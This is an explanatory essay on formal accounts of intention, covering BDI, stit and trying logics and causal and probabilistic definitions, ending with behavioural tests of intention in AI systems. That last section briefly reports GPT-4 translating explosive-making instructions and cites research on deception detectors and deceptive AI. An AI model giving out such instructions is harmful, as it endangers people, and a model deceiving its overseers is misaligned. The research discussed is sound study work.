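BDI systems that act only by carrying out stored intentions can still represent an impulsive action, something like the wave, provided that they can add an entry at the moment of acting. The entry has to be there before the machine can act on it, but the time in the entry shows what kind of intention it is. An entry made at noon for six o'clock is a prior intention, while an entry made at noon for noon is an intention to act now, even if the machine takes a fraction of a second to read it.

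### Acting only on a plan

*Dynamic epistemic logic* studies how events change what people know. Its standard form doesn't represent anyone as performing these events. It treats a teacher's announcement and a visible chemical reaction alike, as events that can each happen only if its *precondition* is true. In *Intentions in Interaction* (2010), Rodenhäuser set out to add agents who act on prior intentions.

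In his model, an intention is a set of events that the agent is prepared to bring about, and a plan is a sequence of intentions. He calls the first intention proximal and the others distal. He describes each event by its precondition, the facts it changes, and a *termination condition*, which determines when the agent should drop the intention. For example, a woman waiting for rescue might intend to shout until the rescue team finds her. The termination condition is that the team has found her, so she may have to shout more than once.

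An agent *i* can perform an event *α* only if the agent's information and plan both *license* it:

- *i* knows that the precondition of *α* is true.
- *α* matches one of the events in the first intention of *i*'s plan.

Rodenhäuser illustrates the use of these conditions with an example. A cupboard has two drawers, one holding chocolate bars and the other recipe books of the same size. Ian knows which is which. Jane doesn't, but she knows that Ian intends to get some chocolate. She sees him open the top drawer, take something out and leave, but cannot tell what he took. She then goes straight to the bottom drawer for a recipe book.

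Jane didn't know which drawer held the chocolate, or whether she had seen Ian take chocolate or a book. The logic combines these possibilities and removes the combinations that cannot occur.

| Where the chocolate is | What Ian takes from the top drawer | Can this happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Top drawer | Chocolate | Yes |
| Top drawer | A recipe book | No, the books are in the bottom drawer |
| Bottom drawer | Chocolate | No, there is none in the top drawer |
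| Bottom drawer | A recipe book | No, Ian's plan would have taken him to the bottom drawer |

The preconditions exclude the second and third cases, but only Ian's intention excludes the last. In the standard logic that case would remain, and Jane would not have learned where anything was. Knowing only that Ian wanted chocolate would not help her, since he might have decided to resist.

Her reasoning is sound only if Ian sticks to his plan. If he might have picked up a recipe book on a whim, she cannot rule out the last case. Rodenhäuser assumes that agents never make mistakes or depart from their intentions, and he leaves those possibilities to future work.

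His other example is a game in which the players' plans end up empty. A referee gives Ian and Jane two consecutive numbers, and each sees only their own. They take turns saying whether they know both numbers. Each intends to say "I don't know" for as long as that is true, then to say "I know" once and drop out. If Ian has 2 and Jane has 3, both first say that they don't know. If Jane had 1, she would have known Ian's number by then, so Ian works out that she has 3 and says that he knows. Jane can then work out his number and says that she knows too. Both players have now carried out their only intention, so their plans are empty.

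From then on, neither of them can do anything in the model, because an event has to match something in the first intention of a plan, and an empty plan has no first intention. If Ian sees someone wave at him after the game, he cannot wave back. Agents in this model only drop intentions, so whoever builds the model would have to add a wave to his plan just beforehand.

The formula [*α*]<sub>*i*</sub> *p* means that *p* will be true afterwards if agent *i* performs *α*. When *i* cannot perform *α*, the formula is automatically true, whatever *p* is. So if Ian's plan is empty, it is true both that his friend will be pleased if he waves and that his friend will not be pleased if he waves.

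The model therefore represents only actions that carry out a prior intention. We could add back the standard logic's events, such as the acid dissolving the zinc. But the man's unplanned wave back would then have to be an event too, since it comes from no plan. It would be in the same category as the chemical reaction, and he would have performed no action. This would not matter if we only wanted to describe people who follow plans, as Rodenhäuser did. As a general definition of acting, however, it treats having no prior intention as having no intention at all.

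### Choosing among futures

*Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) belongs to a tradition that defines agency without mentioning minds. Its central expression is "sees to it that", shortened to *stit*. Stit logics represent time as a tree that branches towards the future. Each complete path through the tree is a *history*, and many histories can pass through the same moment. An agent's options at a moment divide these histories into groups. Choosing an option ensures that the actual history belongs to one group, but does not settle which history in that group it is.

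In one common version, agent *i* sees to it that *p* if two conditions hold:

- *p* is true on every history in the group that *i* has chosen.
- *p* is false on at least one other history that was still possible at that moment.

Suppose a man can wave or keep his hands in his pockets. His hand goes up on every history in which he chooses to wave and on none of the others, so by waving he sees to it that his hand goes up. His friend smiles on only some of the histories in which he waves, so he does not see to it that his friend smiles. The definition applies whether or not he decided beforehand to wave, and a planned phone call would satisfy it in the same way.

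Acid has only one option when zinc falls into it, so its only group of histories contains every history that was still possible. If the zinc dissolves on all of them, the second condition fails, and the acid does not see to anything. Richard Taylor reached the same conclusion because it is never up to the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. But stit logic does not explain which things have options. A lump of radium might emit a particle now or later, and whoever builds the model has to decide whether this is a choice. Some authors count nature as one of the agents, as Herzig and Lorini do in their remedy for the breakfast problem.

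Stit logic distinguishes the wave from the acid, but it doesn't distinguish the wave from things people do unintentionally. If flipping the switch was certain to alert the prowler, Davidson's man saw to it that the prowler was alerted, just as he saw to it that the light came on. Broersen (2011), in *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action*, adds the distinction between intentional and unintentional action. Criminal law recognizes several degrees of intent, and he wanted a logic that could represent them. He separates what agents see to in fact, what they know or believe they are seeing to, and what they see to intentionally. The man alerts the prowler only in the first sense. A runner who notices her shoes wearing out wears them out in the second sense as well, and Broersen's logic can represent this without implying that she does so intentionally.

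Broersen's logic suits the wave better than most logics of intention do, because it applies "intentionally" to a choice that someone is making, not to a state that comes before it. The man waves intentionally if the choice he is now making is intentional under that description. *From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* (Semmling and Wansing 2008) combines the two traditions differently, by adding operators for belief, desire and intention to stit logic so that it can express that someone intends to see to it that *p*. Someone can have that intention without yet seeing to it that *p*, like the person who never builds the squirrel house.

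### Trying

William James's patient intended to raise his arm and thought he had, but it hadn't moved. He did not see to it that his arm went up, and Rodenhäuser's model excludes such failures. Yet it seems wrong to say that he did nothing. In *A logic of intention and attempt*, Lorini and Herzig (2008) give trying a central role, between intention and action.

Herzig and Lorini's slides show how this works. Let TRY(*i*, *a*) mean that agent *i* is about to try to do *a*. With → for "if … then", two axioms connect trying with choice:

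- TRY(*i*, *a*) → CHOOSE(*i*, TRY(*i*, *a*))
- ¬TRY(*i*, *a*) → CHOOSE(*i*, ¬TRY(*i*, *a*))

By the second axiom, someone who is not about to try chooses not to try. The logic does not allow inconsistent choices, so they cannot also choose to try. People therefore try exactly when they choose to try. For doing, the slides give only the first kind of axiom, that someone who is about to do something chooses to do it. The converse fails for the patient, who chose to raise his arm but did not raise it.

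This logic can represent all three kinds of case. The woman has a goal on Monday that leads to a choice to try on Tuesday. The man who waves back chooses to try at the moment of waving, with no earlier goal. Neither the acid nor a patient whose leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee is trying to do anything. The drawback is that the logic allows no gap between choosing to act now and trying. The man who sees that it is seven o'clock and stays in bed has not tried to get up, so he cannot have chosen to try. The logic therefore implies that he is mistaken if he insists that he fully intends to get up this minute.

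*Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic* (Broersen 2011) instead defines an attempt as the choice that gives an agent the best chance of achieving some effect, given what the agent believes others will do. This allows for failure without mentioning a mental act of trying. However, people can try in ways they know are not the best. *Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman 2024) gives the example of someone who tries to push over a wall at its strong section instead of its weak one to get some exercise. The definition also seems too broad. If running the marathon gives a runner her best chance of wearing out her shoes, she would be attempting to wear them out.

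Holguín and Lederman argue that people can try to do something without intending or wanting to do it. Suppose you are playing chess against a much stronger friend, whom you have about a 1 per cent chance of beating. Your friend would be devastated to lose, and just as devastated if you didn't try your hardest. It makes sense to try to win, although you neither want nor intend to win. This is compatible with Herzig and Lorini's axioms, because you do choose to try.

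### Tryings as options

Decision theory is a theory of which option to choose, so it needs an account of what an option is. Even raising your arm may not be an option, since you might be paralysed without knowing it. Some philosophers therefore count an action as an option only if you are bound to do it if you try. Holguín and Lederman argue that trying itself meets this requirement, because anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it.

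They argue that whoever tries to try also tries, partly because the alternative is difficult to make sense of. If I ask whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind, you can hardly answer "No, but I tried to try". It is hard to say what you would have done, or what could have stopped you from trying. They also defend the converse, that whoever tries also tries to try. If someone advises you to try to try something impossible, because it is liberating, you can follow the advice just by trying it.

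A possible counterexample to the converse is a yoga student whose teacher says not to try to breathe from the diaphragm, but to let it happen naturally. The student tries to breathe that way anyway, apparently without trying to try. Holguín and Lederman reply that people can try to do something and also try not to do it. For example, a darts player may have learned that the best way to hit the bullseye is to try to miss it by aiming a foot too high. The reply removes one reason to think the student isn't trying to try, but the example still seems awkward for their view.

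Even if they are right, not every trying is an option. They describe someone with a brain chip that would kill them just before they tried to do a certain thing. That person would still be trying if they tried to try, but they can do neither. The argument shows that tryings meet one demanding condition on options, but a decision theorist still has to say which tryings are open to a particular person.

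Lorini and Herzig's logic fits this view of options well. If people try exactly when they choose to try, then their choice alone can settle whether they try, though whether the arm goes up or the friend answers the phone also depends on other things. The option of trying needs no prior intention. The man who waves back has the option of trying to wave as soon as he sees his friend, even if he hadn't planned to.

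### What an intention is about

Recent work has concentrated on a different question, what else people intend when they intend something. In *Hyperintensional Intention* (November 2025), Khaitovich and Özgün argue that someone can intend one thing without intending another, even when they know the two always go together. A logic is *hyperintensional* if it can distinguish statements that are true in exactly the same possible situations.

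In one of their examples, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50 per cent. By agreeing to it, he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of saving his teeth, but does not intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them. In another, a customer asks a ticket clerk for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves platform 2 at 13:00, but intends only to find the ticket with the right number. The time and platform are irrelevant to the clerk's problem of which ticket to take from the pile.

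Their definition builds on this idea of a problem to solve. An agent in situation *w* intends that *p* if and only if

*R*(*w*) ⊆ [*p*] and *f*(*w*) ∈ *s*(*p*).

*R*(*w*) is the set of situations in which the agent's intentions succeed, and [*p*] is the set in which *p* is true. The first condition therefore requires *p* to be true whenever the agent's intentions succeed. *f*(*w*) is the problem the agent is trying to solve, and *s*(*p*) is the set of problems that bringing about *p* would at least partly solve. The second condition therefore requires *p* to help solve the agent's problem. Whenever the clerk's intentions succeed, the customer gets a ticket for a 13:00 train, which satisfies the first condition. But the departure time is not part of the clerk's problem, so the second condition fails and the clerk does not intend that the customer gets a ticket for a 13:00 train.

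The logic also implies that the player in Bratman's video game cannot intend to hit each of the two targets if the rules make it impossible to hit both. This follows from the principles that someone who intends two things intends both together, and that there must be some situation in which all the agent's intentions succeed. Anyone who thinks, as McCann does, that the player intends each hit must reject one of these principles.

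Khaitovich and Özgün's language has operators for intention and necessity, but none for action or time, so it can express precisely what someone intends but not whether they have begun to do it. An intention to phone a friend tomorrow therefore has the same form as an intention to keep waving. Khaitovich and Özgün propose extending the logic to intentions that change over time. This would be a step towards distinguishing the two cases, but the logic would still need a way to express that an agent acts.

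## Intention in causal models of decision

A woman waters a plant, knowing that it will grow and that some muddy water will run onto the floor. She waters it to make it grow, not to make the floor muddy. Causal models of decision can distinguish the two effects by calculating what she would have done if the plant had been certain to grow anyway.

### Decisions, chance and utility

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) divides the variables in a *causal influence diagram*, which is a type of causal graph, into three kinds. *Decision* variables stand for what an agent chooses, *utility* variables for how good the result is for the agent, and *chance* variables for everything else. A *structural causal influence model* adds an equation for every variable except the decisions, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and random factors outside the graph. An arrow from a variable into a decision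 means that the agent knows the variable's value when choosing.

Once we know the agent's policy (its rule for choosing) and the random factors, the equations determine everything else, so we can calculate the agent's expected utility.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses causal models of decision to define intention. It treats the causal graph as a representation of the agent's beliefs about the world, because what people intend depends on what they believe. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be at least as good were that outcome guaranteed under it.

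Suppose that watering the plant has a utility of −1 for the woman, the plant's growth has a utility of 5 and mud on the floor has a utility of 0. Unless she waters the plant, it won't grow and the floor won't get muddy.

- Watering is worth 5 + 0 − 1 = 4.
- Not watering is worth 0.
- Not watering, with growth guaranteed, is worth 5.
- Not watering, with mud guaranteed, is worth 0.

If the plant were sure to grow anyway, not watering it would be better for her (5 against 4), so she intends to make it grow. If the floor were sure to get muddy anyway, watering the plant would still be better for her (4 against 0), so she does not intend to make the floor muddy.

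The definition also covers means. If we add a variable for wet soil between the watering and the growth, then guaranteeing wet soil also guarantees growth, so she intends to wet the soil too. This agrees with Anscombe's view of the man at the pump, who intends each step towards the poisoning.

### Several reasons, and chance

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 4, so that donating is worth 5. If any one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, keeping her money would be worth 3. She would still donate, so the simple test would imply that she intends none of the benefits. But if any two were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 6, and she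 would not donate.

Under the refined definition, an agent therefore intends an outcome if it belongs to a minimal set, which is a set of outcomes that passes the test and has no smaller part that passes. Each benefit belongs to a pair of this kind, so Alice intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she doesn't care about. No minimal set includes the newsletter, so she does not intend to receive it.

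Ward and colleagues also require the set of situations in which the outcome is guaranteed to be minimal, which matters when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the woman waters her plant in the evening, and rain, which would also make it grow, falls overnight with probability 0.4. Watering is still worth 4, and not watering is now worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. Guaranteeing growth on dry nights is enough to raise the value of not watering to 5, because the plant already grows on rainy nights. The minimal set therefore contains only dry nights, so she intentionally causes the growth only if the night is dry.

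The full condition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′:

E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*, with the outcomes in *Y* fixed as π would have made them in the situations *W*]

Here E is the expected value, *U* is the agent's total utility, and *Y* and *W* must both be minimal.

On a rainy night the woman still waters the plant *in order to* make it grow, although it would have grown without her. We can say she waters it with the intention of making it grow if she intentionally causes growth in at least one situation she considers possible.

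The requirement that *W* be minimal has an awkward consequence. If a warm dry night has probability 0.5 and a cool dry night has probability 0.1, guaranteeing growth on warm dry nights alone makes not watering worth 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than 4. No minimal set then includes the cool nights. The definition therefore implies that she intentionally makes the plant grow on a warm dry night but not on a cool one, although in both cases she wants the growth equally and her watering causes it.

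### What the graph shows

A causal graph can sometimes rule out an intention without any numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that outcome to the agent's utility. When the woman waters her plants, such a path runs through their growth. No such path runs through the mud, because nothing she cares about depends on it, so she doesn't intend it. A path doesn't guarantee intention, though, since Ward and colleagues prove only that for any graph with such a path, *some* choice of equations and policy makes the agent intend the outcome.

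Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on which variables we include. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which Ward and colleagues build on, describes a student for whom studying itself has a utility of −1. Studying gets her good grades, worth 10, and the grades get her a job, also worth 10, so studying is worth 19 in total. If the grades were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 20, because the job follows from the grades. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. She therefore intends to get good grades but not to get the job, even though the job is half of what she gains.

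The later definition gives the same result because it has the same minimality requirement. To fix this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job then passes the test, while guaranteeing only one does not, so she intends both. But adding the variable does not change her reasons for studying.

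### The definition that came before

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defined intending an outcome in two steps. First, the agent must intend to affect the variable, by a test much like the one above. Second, the outcome must be the best value of that variable that the agent considers possible. The second step causes a problem in an example from Ward and colleagues, in which a recommendation algorithm shows a user addictive videos to keep them watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest reward, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. By the older definition, the algorithm intends only this lucky outcome, because it is the best one, and not the ordinary watching that it chose the videos to produce. By the newer definition, agents can intend only what they believe they can influence, so the algorithm intends the ordinary watching but not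 the lucky outcome.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define when an *action* is intended. The agent must have performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better. They conclude that Chisholm's nephew did not intend to run over the pedestrian, because he would have judged it better not to. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion by representing the pedestrian and the uncle as separate variables in the nephew's model of the world.

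Davidson's climber is a harder case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he had no alternative when his hands loosened, so he did not intend to let go. They say that a climber who lets go deliberately would have alternatives, but he may make the same movement at the same moment. The two climbers differ only in whether the loosening was under their control, and a causal theory of action has to explain that difference. Whoever builds the model already assumes an answer when choosing whether to represent the loosening as a decision.

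### The planner, the impulsive waterer and the rain

Suppose one woman decided yesterday to water her plant today, and another notices her own plant and waters it on impulse. For both, watering has the same benefits and drawbacks as in the first example. The plant also grows and the floor gets muddy when it rains.

| | Watering | Not watering | Not watering, growth guaranteed | Not watering, mud guaranteed | Verdict |
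|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned yesterday | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Intends growth, not mud |
| On impulse | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Intends growth, not mud |
| Rain | – | – | – | – | No test |

The sums for the two women are identical because yesterday's plan does not appear in them. We could add the plan to the graph as something the first woman remembers, but the verdict stays the same as long as the plan does not change what her options are worth.

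Definitions of intention that do not require planning are not unusual. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that the definition Duff proposed for the law in 1990 does not require it. Under that definition, people act with the intention of causing a result if they want it, believe their action might cause it and act because of that belief.

We cannot make this comparison for the rain, because its graph has no decision variable and so no policy to compare with an alternative. The model therefore groups the impulsive woman with the planner rather than with the rain. In Rodenhäuser's logic, by contrast, an unplanned wave could only be an event like a chemical reaction.

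But the test alone does not distinguish the women from the rain. If a modeller represented the rain as a decision, with a utility of 5 for growth and a cost of 1, the calculation would give the same result, and the rain would count as intending to make the plant grow. As in stit logic, the modeller has to decide beforehand which things make choices.

### Adding a prior intention

Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from intentional action and from intentions for the future. Someone who doodles for no further reason acts intentionally, but the model is little help in his case, because under it he can intend only whatever value doodling has in itself. Someone who intends to water the plant tomorrow has not yet made the choice to which the test applies.

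In an appendix, they suggest that their account also covers commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy commits its future decisions. This seems to count too much as commitment. A policy covers every situation the agent might meet, so it might include the rule "if someone waves, wave back". A man who follows that rule need not have formed an intention to wave before he saw his friend.

To represent a prior intention, we would need at least two decisions, one to settle what to do and another to do it, but the definition covers only one. Something would also have to carry the result of the first decision to the second. Suppose the woman has enough water for only one of two plants, a fern and a fig, and yesterday she settled on the fern. Growth is worth 5 for either plant, so the existing model doesn't explain why she waters the fern rather than the fig.

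We could store her commitment as a variable and make today's choice depend on it. For example, she might keep to the fern unless another option is better by at least 1. If the fig's growth turns out to be worth 5.5, she still waters the fern, while someone without a plan waters the fig. To test whether the commitment matters, we could change it, leave her beliefs and values alone, and see whether her choice changes. Such a model would capture Bratman's idea that an intention settles a question and resists reconsideration. It would not solve the problem of deviant causes, since a commitment could also change what someone does by making her nervous.

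*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a more detailed stored commitment for AI systems, with a target, a priority, a condition for keeping it, a condition for dropping it and a list of permitted kinds of behaviour. The system separately works out how strongly each commitment pushes it to act now, given the current situation. A commitment can therefore exist for a long time without leading to action, as the intention to build a squirrel house does.

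Another approach draws on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who let the modeller choose which alternatives to compare an action with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results, but if it is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. A prior intention to work could similarly remove not working from the alternatives. But the model would then wrongly imply that a man who decided last week to get a job no longer takes one in order to earn money.

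### Blocking an effect instead of guaranteeing it

Compagno asked whether smokers would stop if one effect of smoking were removed. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) turns that question into an experiment. For example, to find out whether athletes train in order to win medals, we could bar randomly chosen athletes from competitions and see whether they train less.

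Compagno distinguishes three ways to mistake an athlete's aim. We might suppose that people train to get fit when they are training for something that fitness leads to, such as a longer life, or for a separate effect, such as medals. We can test either possibility by blocking that effect without blocking fitness. They might also be training for something on the way to fitness, such as losing weight. Blocking weight loss would block fitness too, so Compagno suggests blocking fitness instead, by restricting protein. If people still lose weight and go on training, fitness was not their aim.

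Both tests give the same results for the plant. If the plant could not grow, watering it would be worth −1 and the woman would stop, but she would still water it if the floor stayed clean. The tests give different results for Alice. If the donation no longer earned her a tax deduction, it would still be worth 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, and she would still donate. She would also donate if either of the other two benefits were blocked instead. Blocking the benefits one at a time therefore suggests that she intends none of them, and we would have to block them in combination to discover her reasons.

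Compagno also concludes that intentions are not causes, arguing that the relation between an action and its aim cannot be causal because boiling water does not turn on the stove beneath it. This shows that the boiling does not cause someone to turn on the stove, but Davidson thought the cause was the person's desire and belief. The ban on competitions can change how much athletes train only if they learn about it, which suggests that their beliefs are among the causes.

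### Measuring intention by probabilities

A *Markov decision process* describes the world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the possible next states. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses these models to measure how far an agent's behaviour points towards a goal. For a given state, let *P*<sub>max</sub> and *P*<sub>min</sub> be the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the goal that any policy could give, and let *P* be the probability under the agent's own policy. Then

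agency = *P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>

intention quotient = (*P* − *P*<sub>min</sub>) / (*P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>)

The quotient is 1 if the agent does everything possible to reach the goal and 0 if it does everything possible to avoid it. Agency measures how much the agent's choices matter, and so how much weight the quotient deserves. The earlier *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) starts from the strict case of an agent with perfect information. Such an agent shows evidence of intending a goal only if no other policy would make the goal more likely.

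Cano Córdoba applied the measure to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road beside a parked truck. The car's intention quotient for the collision was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, below the 0.50 he required for a verdict. He then varied the conditions, for instance by removing the truck or making the road less slippery. Over 21 versions, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency reached 0.50, so he concluded that the behaviour showed evidence of intent. He also compared three drivers he had designed. One programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance scored 0.86, a reckless one 0.53 and a cautious one 0.14. These scores show that the measure can detect differences he built in.

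The measure does less well with side effects. If the woman waters her plant, both growth and mud are certain, and if she does not, neither happens. The agency and the intention quotient are therefore 1 for both effects, and the measure gives as much evidence that she intended the mud as that she intended the growth. We could separate them by giving her a saucer to put under the pot and seeing whether she used it. Cano Córdoba accepts that the method does not model what the agent believes and can only provide evidence of intention.

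He also defines *commitment*. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its intention quotient stays high as long as the goal is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. A plan would explain this steady pattern of behaviour, but a series of separate choices could also produce it. In the basic model the agent's action depends only on the current state, so yesterday's plan can affect what it does today only if we make the plan part of that state.

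### Tests on AI systems

Researchers cannot directly observe the beliefs and values of most AI systems, so Ward and colleagues proposed a behavioural version of their definition, which tests whether a system changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed. They proved that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

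In 2024 they applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program, it still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places adapted to where the coin was, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

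Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. They point out that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

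The same difficulty affects any test that changes a prompt, because the new words can change what the model takes the situation to be as well as what is guaranteed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The proof that the two definitions agree also assumes a system that always does what is best for its goals. But Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found that most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they were given.

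Later in 2024, Ward, Yang and colleagues turned the test into multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. For example, a model might suggest a painkiller to a user with a headache, and the researchers would then add that the user had already taken one. A model counted as intending to help if it chose a helpful answer the first time and a *different* helpful answer the second. Larger models scored higher within each family, and the best, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, scored almost perfectly. The questions are a more systematic test than single conversations, but a model could also pass by learning not to recommend what someone has already done.

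*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This seems to reveal the designers' intention, which the system need not share.

These tests concern the aim of what a system is doing, not whether it had a plan beforehand. Asking the system is not a reliable way to learn whether it had one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers a language model told to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. If we run the game many times with no randomness until the final answer, the model is in exactly the same state each time before the user asks. If its answers still differ, it had not already settled on a particular number in each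 game. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of treating the later report as proof of an earlier choice *deferred commitment*.

Looking inside the model is more promising. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through small mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, so its behaviour alone gave a confusing picture of its goal. They could also decode several of its upcoming moves from its internal activity. Before the model reasoned in words, this activity carried more information about later moves, and afterwards it carried more about the next one.

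A plan that researchers can decode before the moves begin is a better candidate for a prior intention than any later output from the model. But the model might contain information about future moves that doesn't guide them. To show that the plan works as a commitment, researchers would have to alter it, keep the maze and the goal the same, and see whether the model took a different route.
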